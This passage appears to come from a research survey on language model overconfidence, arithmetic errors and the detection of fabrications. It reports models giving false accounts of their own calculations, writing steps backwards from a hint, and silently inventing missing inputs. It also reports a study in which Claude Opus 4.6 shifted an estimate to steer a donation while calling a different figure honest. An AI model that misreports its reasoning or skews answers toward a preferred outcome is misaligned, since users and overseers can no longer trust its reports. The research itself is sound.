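A model can express uncertainty about an estimate by giving a range. Epstein and colleagues asked for ranges between two whole powers of ten, with a stated chance of containing the true answer. They tested three commercial models of undisclosed size: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a cheap Grok model, identified as Grok-3-mini in the paper's description but Grok 4 Fast in its results. The ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time, which means about 175 misses in 500 questions instead of the expected five.

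Errors in the answer key can't explain a gap that large. If one printed answer in 20 were wrong, accurate 99% ranges would still contain about 94% of the printed answers.

Asking GPT-4o mini for higher confidence barely changed how often its ranges contained the answer. They did so 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. The model's token probabilities reflected more uncertainty than its written ranges. Epstein and colleagues had the model answer with a single exponent and recorded the probability of each possible answer. Starting with the most likely exponent, they added up the probabilities until they reached the requested confidence, then took the range from the lowest to the highest exponent included. These ranges contained the answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the same three confidence levels.

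An appendix reports the same overconfidence in three open models: TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), OpenHermes 2.5 (7 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion). It gives their results only as plotted curves, so the evidence of overconfidence is less precise for small open models than for the commercial ones.

Models are also overconfident outside Fermi questions. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 commercial and open models for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it was allowed. The rate was 9.5% for the small commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42.6% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve the rate.

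Large models did better in Qin and Andriushchenko's *QuantSightBench* (2026), where they forecast figures in the news and could search older articles. Their 90% confidence ranges contained the eventual figure 61.5% to 79.1% of the time. Most models reached at least 80% for answers between 1 and 10 but fell below 65% for answers above 100,000. More thinking helped some models here, raising Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 65% to 73%.

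### Widening the ranges

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, a user can measure the problem on practice questions and widen later ranges to compensate. Epstein and colleagues did this with a method called conformal prediction:

1. Ask the model for ranges on n practice questions with known answers.
2. Score each range by how far the true answer y lies outside its limits L and U, using s = max(L − y, y − U). The score is negative if y is safely inside.
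3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the desired confidence.
4. Widen each new range by that score at both ends.

Suppose there are nine practice questions and the desired confidence is 80%. Then k is 0.8 × 10, or 8. If the scores in powers of ten are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, the eighth is 3, so a new range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ widens to 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁷. With 500 practice questions and a desired confidence of 99%, k would be 496.

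The corrected ranges contained the truth about as often as they should have. The method guarantees this on average if the new questions resemble the practice ones, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular range contains the truth. It also widens every range by the same amount, whether the question is easy or hard.

Epstein and colleagues also scored the ranges for usefulness:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance by which the range misses the truth

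Conformal prediction reduced the average score at 99% confidence by 59%, according to the published table (lower is better). But at that level, the score adds 1 point for each order of magnitude of a range's width and 200 for each order of magnitude by which the range misses the true value. A range dozens of orders of magnitude wide could still score well, although it would be almost useless.

Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each range in proportion to its original width, so a wide range given for a hard question gets a larger correction. They say ranges need to expand two to five times, but their formula extends the range by that multiple of its full width on each side of the estimate, which makes the corrected range four to ten times as wide as the original.

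### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" hypothesis to explain why the ranges are too narrow. Under this hypothesis, everything a model has learned about a question implies a broad spread of possible answers, but each time the model is asked, it uses only a random slice containing a fraction β of the total probability and treats that slice as the whole.

If β is 0.65 and the broad spread is accurate, a 90% range covers 90% of the slice and contains the truth about 59% of the time (0.90 × 0.65). The figures for 95% and 99% ranges are 62% and 64%. GPT-4o mini's results were close to these, at 63%, 59% and 64%.

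The match is suggestive, but a simpler explanation also fits. The model may write a range of the usual width whatever percentage the prompt contains. Asking the same question repeatedly could help decide between the two explanations. If the tunnel hypothesis is true and the model draws on a different slice each time, its ranges should fall in different places, and combining their outer limits in the right way should recover the full spread. Epstein and colleagues prove that this would work if the hypothesis is true, but report no experiment testing it.

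### Checking the inputs

None of these studies systematically checks whether a model's stated inputs are accurate or whether its cited sources for them exist, and no such study of small models seems to have been published. The percentages above therefore measure wrong totals and bad ranges, and there is no comparable rate for invented inputs.

Kalyan and colleagues thought fully automatic checking was infeasible when a model could choose its own facts. When they supplied the facts, they scored which ones a model used but not whether it copied the numbers correctly. One fine-tuned version of T5, an older Google model, got a perfect score for its facts even though it estimated the number of punctuation marks in a book by dividing 5,000 sentences by 0.005 marks. Researchers could now have a model with web search check each input, as Chakrabarti did for claims in longer texts.

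Fortuna and Bertalanič provide indirect evidence that inputs are a serious problem. In one experiment, a pool of five models listed their inputs and a calculator multiplied them, which removed multiplication mistakes. But the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Adding a list of real reference values, such as the world's population, made the results even worse. They attribute this to the choice of inputs, since multiplying several wrong inputs can produce a larger error than making one wrong guess. The change of prompt may also have contributed.

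They also tried a prompt to address unsupported inputs, which told the model to label each quantity as known or bounded and to rework the estimate without any quantity it could not bound. This was one of five solving methods that they divided among the models in a team. Together the methods reduced the team's error by 4.6%, but the result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They do not report how well the labelling prompt worked alone or whether the models' labels were accurate.

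The clearest example of what readers can miss when they see only the final number comes from a much larger model. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million and to a bad one otherwise. The model's summarized reasoning started with about 450 spots per giraffe and 120,000 giraffes, which gives 54 million. It then tried 400 spots (48 million), then 350, and finally 300, which gives 36 million. Along the way, it called 48 million its honest answer regardless of how the question was framed.

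One such record could show an ordinary change of mind, so Betley and colleagues also reversed the condition, making the good donation depend on a high estimate. Across repeated trials, most models gave estimates that depended on which side of the threshold led to the good donation. An estimate of 36 million looks reasonable by itself, and only the changing number of spots per giraffe shows how the model arrived at it.

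## Wrong steps and false explanations in arithmetic

A Fermi estimate depends on guessed inputs. In ordinary arithmetic, the question contains the inputs and a rule fixes the answer, so anyone with a calculator can check it exactly. A model also doesn't need to have memorized the answer. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for a small model to memorize, but 100 one-digit sums and a rule for carrying are enough to add any pair.

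Models still make several kinds of mistakes. Suppose someone asks what a library pays for 36 novels and 59 atlases at £4 each. The right answer is £380, since 36 + 59 = 95 and 95 × 4 = 380.

- Wrong result: the model answers £360.
- Wrong intermediate step: it writes 36 + 59 = 85, then correctly multiplies 85 by 4 and answers £340.
- False account: it answers £380 but describes a method it didn't use.
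- Missing information: the user forgets to give the price, and the model answers £380 anyway.

Most of the evidence comes from models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It doesn't apply to the largest models, which now prove previously unproven theorems.

### How models add

When a model gives a sum without writing out any steps, it computes the answer entirely within its layers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined this in four pretrained models: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and two versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). They concluded that the models relied on many neurons, the individual units of the MLP sublayers, each responding to a simple pattern in the numbers, rather than on a general method like the column addition taught in schools or a memorized table of answers.

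Nikankin and colleagues' main example is 226 − 68. One neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Suppose another neuron raises the logits of numbers ending in 8. Together they raise 158, 168 and 178 the most, and further neurons can raise 158, the right answer, above the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

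About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the 8-billion-parameter model's arithmetic, and 91% of these fitted a recognizable pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Problems that the model got wrong still had plenty of matching neurons, but together those neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer than they did in problems it got right. The model therefore seems to produce wrong answers by the same process as right ones.

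Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how models represent the numbers themselves. They tested GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In each model, the activations for a number a were close to a combination of a itself and its position on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

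On the circle with T = 10, the number 36 is 0.6 of a turn from the start and 59 is 0.9 of a turn, ignoring full turns. Adding the angles gives 1.5 turns, which ends at 0.5, so the last digit is 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles add up to 0.95 of a turn, which is the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm.

Replacing the activations for one of the numbers with this simplified version preserved most of the information the model needed for the sum. The same description worked less well for multiplication and division, so the models must also represent numbers in other ways. The circles and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same process, because a neuron that favours answers ending in 5 could get that information from the circle with T = 10.

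### A false account of a right answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave about 92. Another group computed the last digit, using what amounts to a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

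The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The trace for the answer contained the rough and exact groups of features but no sign of this procedure. The arithmetic in the explanation is correct, so checking it with a calculator can't reveal that the explanation is false.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but learns to calculate through separate adjustments to its parameters. If so, it describes carrying digits because people do, much as it might give an invented author a career.

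The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. One example was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A model can therefore calculate the year in a reference without having memorized it, and a reader can't tell from the reference that it did so.

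A false explanation can also hide that a model is guessing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude for the cosine of a large number. The model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to that answer. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it could have missed a calculation in the first case. The backward steps are stronger evidence of a false explanation, because the researchers could see the hint influencing them.

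### Why carrying causes errors

According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama 3 8B handles each digit position with a separate group of neurons. Separate groups are not always enough, because a carry makes one digit depend on the digits to its right. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to work out each carry before it writes the digits that produce it.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, which they asked to add three ten-digit numbers. It got about 86% of the digits right, and most of its errors were off by one. They explain these errors with a quantity they call the carry potential:

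Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum for the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651.

The model's errors looked as if it were estimating Φ with a random error of about 0.05 (one standard deviation). An error of that size almost never matters when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 0.98 it would push the estimate past 1 about 34% of the time and add a false carry. The observed errors did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number.

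Wen and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the column total and the carry from the activations. Combining the two readings gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while substituting the true column total raised it only to 90.5%, so the model's information about carries was weaker than its information about column totals.

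Probes can sometimes read the correct digit from a model's internal activations even when the model writes a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on three-digit sums, using a set balanced between right and wrong answers. Their probes recovered the correct hundreds digit more than 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues caution that the probes may be working out the digit from partial information rather than finding a finished answer that the model failed to write.

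A probe may also read information that the model does not use. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found readable carry information in Olmo 3 7B, then tried to swap it between pairs of problems. If the model relied on that information, the swap should have changed one predictable digit of the answer. This happened in at most 12.5% of 64 pairs, although the swap may have targeted the wrong part of the activations.

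### Why a model misses a wrong sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether four small instruction-tuned models that can add also notice wrong sums. The test used one-digit sums with two-digit results, and every model could complete all of them correctly.

The researchers put the sums into short worked solutions to problems such as how many apples Jane has. Some faulty solutions had a wrong sum, such as 5 + 8 = 16, followed by the right number of apples, 13. Others had the right sum followed by the wrong number of apples. In the hardest version, the two errors matched, so the solution gave 5 + 8 = 16 and then 16 apples. The model had to label each solution as valid or invalid. It scored only if it correctly labelled both the faulty solution and a matching correct one, so random guessing would score 25%.

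| Model (parameters) | Error in the sum only | Error in the final answer only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion) | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 90% | 89% | 41% |

The models could mostly spot an error when the sum and the final answer disagreed, but they missed it when the same wrong number appeared in both. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two numbers. A probe could generally read the correct sum only in higher layers, after this comparison. Phi-3-mini was the only model in which a probe could read the sum fairly well in the middle layers, which may be why it caught the most repeated errors.

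The researchers then copied activations from layer 22 of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 into layer 1, which made information about the correct sum available before the comparison. The model's score on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model had the information, but too late for the comparison. The models had to give their verdict as the next word, so they might do better if they could write out the sum again first.

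### How errors compound

If every step of a calculation must be right, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole calculation is right is

P = pⁿ

where p is the accuracy of each step and n is the number of steps. With 98% accuracy, ten steps come out right 82% of the time. With 90%, the figure is 35%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on two-digit sums was 98.0%, so ten such sums in a row would give it about an 82% chance of a perfect run. GPT-J, at 80.5%, would have an 11% chance.

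To get all ten steps of a problem right 90% of the time, a model must get each step right about 99% of the time. Small improvements in basic arithmetic can therefore greatly improve accuracy on long problems.

Errors are not fully independent, because some problems are harder than others. Errors cluster in the harder problems, so more calculations are entirely correct than the formula predicts. A model may also correct an earlier mistake. But the results on repeated errors suggest that small models are likely to leave a wrong number uncorrected once they have copied it into the next line. In the library example, every step after 36 + 59 = 85 is consistent with that wrong sum.

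Sun and colleagues used their probes to find steps that looked wrong in Gemma 2 2B's written solutions to word problems, then asked the model to redo those steps. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct ones wrong.

### Writing out the steps

Writing a calculation down lets a model use each result as input for the next step, instead of doing everything in a few forward passes, but it doesn't always help. Dalton tested Olmo 3 7B on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers after each of three stages of training: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred replies, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Written steps brought a statistically significant gain over answering directly only after the last stage, when the gain was 6.2 percentage points.

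This comparison includes only problems where both replies finished within 2,048 tokens, because the final model sometimes kept writing without reaching an answer. The gain was also not significantly larger than the one after the first stage. Swapping the written steps between versions gave a clearer result. All three versions answered more accurately with steps written by the final model, which suggests that the last stage improved the steps the model wrote more than its ability to use them.

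Dalton also blocked the model's attention to individual statements in its own working. In the final model, blocking a statement about a carry changed later predictions more than blocking a random statement. Carries that a model writes before its answer can therefore be part of the calculation, unlike the carrying that Claude 3.5 Haiku described after answering.

*Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with written reasoning, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 52.0% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems that mostly take two to eight steps. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 77.1%. On the harder problems in MATH500, the two models scored 26.4% and 43.7%. If a typical GSM8K problem took four independent steps, the GSM8K scores would correspond to about 85% and 94% accuracy per step. Many of the errors may come from misreading the problem, so these figures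 don't measure how well the models add. The paper doesn't report how the same models do without written steps.

### Problems with a missing number

Qiu and colleagues also took a set of GSM8K problems and removed a sentence containing a necessary number from each one. If the library problem lacked its price, for example, a good reply would ask for the price or say that the total is 95 times the price. The table shows how often four small models identified such problems as incomplete.

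| Model (parameters) | No hint | Told that information may be missing | After special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 24.2% | 79.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 4.6% | 45.7% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 52.6% | 88.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 28.0% | 81.5% | 88.0% |

These models identified incomplete problems much more often when given a simple hint, so they could often detect missing information but didn't check for it by default. The rate also depends on the problem set. Without a hint, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 identified 90.5% of incomplete problems from another collection, MetaMATH.

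Replies to incomplete problems often contained an early sign of doubt, such as "we need to know", before the model introduced a number with "let us assume" and carried on. In preliminary tests, more than 47% of the text came after the first sign of doubt. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) found a similar pattern in large reasoning models. In about 20% of their failures on such problems, the need to ask for information appeared in the reasoning, but the model answered anyway. This pattern resembles the weak late push towards abstention in the commit-abstain circuit.

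"Assuming that each book costs £4, the total is £380" is a usable reply because it states its assumption, like a Fermi estimate that labels an input as a guess. It becomes misleading when the final answer leaves out the assumption.

### Whether reasoning training helps

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers can make this problem worse. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with training in which about 30% of the problems lacked necessary information. The study scored replies to 274 incomplete problems. Asking for the missing information scored highest, followed by giving a formula containing the unknown, declining to answer, and silently inventing a number.

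| Model | Measure | Before this training | Rewarded for answers only | Trained on incomplete problems too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Incomplete problems | 22.8 | 8.7 | 51.7 |
| | GSM8K | 83.7% | 93.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Incomplete problems | 29.2 | 5.3 | 57.2 |
| | GSM8K | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Incomplete problems | 3.3 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| | GSM8K | 80.4% | 84.2% | 81.4% |

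Rewarding only answers made both Qwen models better at ordinary problems and worse at incomplete ones. Llama improved slightly on both, but its score on incomplete problems started near zero and could hardly have fallen. The harm also depends on the measure. On two other sets of unanswerable problems, Qwen3-8B's score on a simpler measure of declining rose after answer-only training, from 72.6 to 74.1 and from 45.8 to 52.1. The model may have become less likely to ask a question or give a formula without becoming less likely to decline.

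Including incomplete problems in training clearly helped all three models, though they scored 2 to 4 points lower on GSM8K than with answer-only training. Tong and colleagues used the same ranking of replies for training and scoring, which favours their method, but the gains are probably too large for this to explain all of them.

Qiu and colleagues trained models more interactively. When a model correctly said that information was missing, it received the missing sentence and could then solve the problem. It got a larger reward for asking early and a penalty for asking when nothing was missing. Half the training problems were complete. After training, the two Qwen2.5 models wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of complete problems, according to the published precision and recall figures.

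Their GSM8K scores also rose, from 52.0% to 69.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.1% to 83.7% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Some of this gain probably comes from the extra practice on complete problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found no loss on 450 hard mathematics problems after training on incomplete ones. With eight attempts per problem, the share solved rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for a Qwen3 model and from 76.7% to 77.8% for a DeepSeek model, differences of two and five problems.

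### What a calculator changes

None of these arithmetic studies gave the models a calculator. A calculator would prevent arithmetic errors in any step where the model sends it the right numbers and operation and copies the result correctly. The model could still choose the wrong operation or misread the problem.

Suppose a model sets up each step correctly 97% of the time and does the arithmetic correctly 98% of the time. Over ten steps, it has about a 60% chance of getting everything right. A perfect calculator raises this to 74%, and the remaining failures all come from setting up the steps. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's Fermi experiment, the inputs were mostly bad guesses, and the estimates got worse even though a calculator multiplied them.

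A calculator doesn't supply a price that is missing from the question. If the model invents a price of £4, the calculator will multiply 95 by 4 and return 380. But it can log the numbers it receives, so a user can see that £4 was never in the question. The log also shows which operations the calculator ran, which makes it easier to catch the model describing them falsely.

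## How fabrications are detected

Every way of detecting a fabrication relies on a comparison, such as checking a calculator's log against the question. Public records are the best basis for comparison, but they cover published papers far better than private events like a nurse missing a bus. Without records, a checker can compare the reply with the model's other replies to the same question, look for warning signs in the model's activations, or ask a second model.

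### Checking against outside records

Searching the web for an exact title catches most invented references. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) searched Bing for each reference's title in quotation marks and counted the reference as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists then labelled 100 of GPT-4's references by hand. One agreed with the search on all 100, and the others each agreed on 99.

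A search can miss real papers and accept invented ones. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a tool for looking up real papers in scholarly databases, and 11.1% of the lookups found nothing. The share was 14.7% for recent papers and 18.2% for papers on AI, which include many preprints and workshop papers. An invented reference can pass the check if it closely resembles a real paper, as Naser's matching rule allows, or if other papers already cite it.

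People are harder to look up than papers because many real people leave no public trace, and a checker has to search for a name together with the job and employer, as Brzozowski and Chung did for Elena Vasquez. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of search by having Claude 4 Sonnet, a large commercial model with web access, check every person, organization, place, date and citation in a text. To measure its accuracy, they planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 (81%) but also flagged 15.8% of the details the researchers had not changed. At these rates, in a biography with 10 invented details and 30 real ones, it would catch about eight inventions and wrongly flag about five real details.

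### Tools that check links and repair references

The tool urlhealth, from Rao and colleagues, automates the Wayback Machine check they used to count invented links. Some websites block automated visitors, and urlhealth labels links to them "unknown". When the researchers opened 600 unknown links in a real browser, 89% led to pages that existed.

Rao and colleagues let three large commercial models use the tool to correct their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures leave out the unknown links, which made up 10% to 20% of proposed links. If 11% of those were dead, as in the browser check, the share of dead links would rise by one or two percentage points. GPT-5-nano kept proposing flagged links, and 7.5% of its links were still dead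 after correction. A link can also work even if the page doesn't support the claim.

Rao and Callison-Burch's tool, clibib, repairs references. Given a DOI or another identifier, it fetches the publisher's record, so no model has to write the authors or page numbers. The researchers got the best results by separating the work into stages:

1. The model writes the reference using ordinary web search.
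2. The software looks up the paper and checks that the titles share at least 30% of their distinct words, ignoring common ones such as "in".
3. The model compares its reference with the record and corrects it field by field.

Across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, this raised the share of entirely correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when GPT-5 and Claude searched and corrected in a single stage.

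The 30% cutoff is loose. "Crack Detection in Steel Bridges" and "Crack Detection in Concrete Tunnels" share two of six distinct words, or 33%, so the software would accept the wrong record and the model would have to detect the mismatch.

The test also favours the tool, because Rao and Callison-Burch used clibib to build much of their answer key. Every paper they asked about was real, so the results don't show how well the tool handles invented ones. An invented paper has no correct record, so the right repair is to delete the reference. Even with real papers, the tool fully corrected 57.9% of references that had one or two wrong fields but only two of the 14 in which the model had mostly described a different paper.

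### Asking the same question again

A user without records can ask the model the same question several times. A model that knows the answer will usually repeat it, while a model that is guessing may guess differently each time. The best-known method for longer text is SelfCheckGPT:

1. Generate the reply to be checked.
2. Generate several more replies to the same prompt, with random sampling switched on.
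3. For each sentence in the first reply, ask a model whether each of the new replies supports it.
4. Score the sentence by the share of new replies that don't support it.

Suppose the first reply says that Elena Hartwood is an environmental engineer, and only two of ten new replies support this. The sentence scores 0.8, which suggests that the claim is invented. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes other versions of the method, which replace step 3 with comparisons of wording, quiz questions about the text, or a model trained to spot contradictions. The original paper, *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), tested the method on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. Asking a model, as in step 3, worked best but required a lot of computation.

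Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, suits short answers better. The software collects several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, so "Leeds" and "She studied in Leeds" count as one answer. It then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a version that needs only the text of the answers:

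H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Hartwood studied, and it answers Leeds four times, York three times, Bristol twice and Exeter once. The entropy is

0.4 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 1.28

Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers were Leeds, they would form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be 0. Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30.

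A high uncertainty score is a reason to distrust an answer, but it doesn't show which answer is right. In an example from *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a model names Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once as the capital of Canada. Choosing the most common answer would still give the wrong city, because the capital is Ottawa.

Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, even before they are grouped. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate the entropy with 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

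### How well sampling works

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues used repeated sampling to detect invented references from six models, including the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Asking directly whether a paper exists can fail because some models are biased towards a particular answer, so the researchers also asked three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the paper. In their illustration, a model twice confirms that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but names Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as its authors in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

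Agrawal and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent author lists for invented references and often gave the correct authors for real ones. This test looks less reliable for obscure papers, because Zhong and colleagues later found that even large models name almost entirely wrong authors for real papers with few citations. Inconsistent answers therefore suggest that the model lacks reliable information about the paper, but the paper may still exist.

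Sampling also works less well on long replies. Obeso and colleagues report that, for Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for names, dates and other details in long factual replies. One likely reason is that a second sampled biography can leave out a true detail because there are many others to choose from. An invented anecdote in a blog post would also vary between samples for this reason, even if the user had asked for fiction.

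In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, eight of them small. They asked each model 200 questions about recurring events, such as who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2020, and collected 150 answers to each. SelfCheckGPT was 82.0% accurate and semantic entropy 78.5%. But judging from the other published scores, roughly four-fifths or more of SelfCheckGPT's test cases belonged to one class, so always giving the same verdict would have been almost as accurate. The researchers also kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. This excluded questions that a model always got wrong, where sampling is least able to catch errors.

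Ricco and colleagues developed a method for labelling many answers to one question. It converts each answer into a list of numbers and learns a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. The method worked well with 30 to 50 labelled answers, but the directions for different questions were almost unrelated, so someone would have to label a new set of answers for every question.

### Consistent and wrong

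The main objection to sampling is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a fictional software developer Marcus Chen in all 100 attempts, so its answers would have an entropy of zero. Shared errors cause the same problem in Fermi estimation, where 30 answers can agree closely and all be far too high.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model). For each wrong answer to a trivia or science question, they generated 15 more answers. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Semantic entropy distinguished errors that were not self-consistent from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, close to or below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

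This failure follows partly from the definition, since 16 answers with the same meaning always have an entropy of zero. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Sampling should therefore catch a larger share of a small model's errors than of a large model's, although the small model makes more errors in total.

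In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose scoring groups of answers by the model's logits, because converting logits to probabilities discards information about the model's uncertainty. They report better detection than with semantic entropy, but the method needs access to the logits.

### Filters for references

Repeating a prompt is more useful for checking references, because a model can produce many different titles and is unlikely to invent the same one twice. Naser ran each prompt three times on ten models and checked how often repeated titles were real.

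| Where the title appeared | Share that were real |
|---|---|
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |
| One of three runs of the same model | 28.6% |
| Two or three runs of the same model | 88.9% |

The filters probably work less well than this when models cite purely from memory. If the counts include the prompts that supplied a list of real papers, some of the agreement comes from models choosing from the same list. Models from the same company are also less independent than models from different companies. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more titles than most pairs did. Keeping only repeated titles also discards some real papers, probably the obscure ones that are hardest to find by other means.

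Naser also trained a classifier to recognize invented references from their text alone. It uses 27 features, such as the number of authors, the length of the journal's name and whether the title contains a colon. On average, the rejected references had fewer authors than the accepted ones (1.81 vs. 2.07) and used "et al." less often (5% vs. 22%). The classifier had an AUROC of 0.876 on references from models in its training data and 0.834 on references from models it had not seen. Among the unseen models, it ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o mini.

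The classifier needs no database and takes less than a millisecond per reference, so it could help decide which references to look up first. Deleting references based on its output alone would be unwise, because its training data included the references chosen from lists, and a model could change several of the features just by following an instruction to name every author.

### Reading the model's activations

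Someone who runs an open model can look for signs of fabrication in its activations. The usual tool is a probe trained on replies with known errors. Obeso and colleagues used one to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. For each token, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one of the last layers, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. A name or date receives the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits might be wrong.

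The researchers trained the probes on trivia answers and on long replies that Claude had checked by web search. They also trained a stronger version that adds a small set of adjustable weights to the model's layers. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of reply | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with added weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
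| Long medical replies | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
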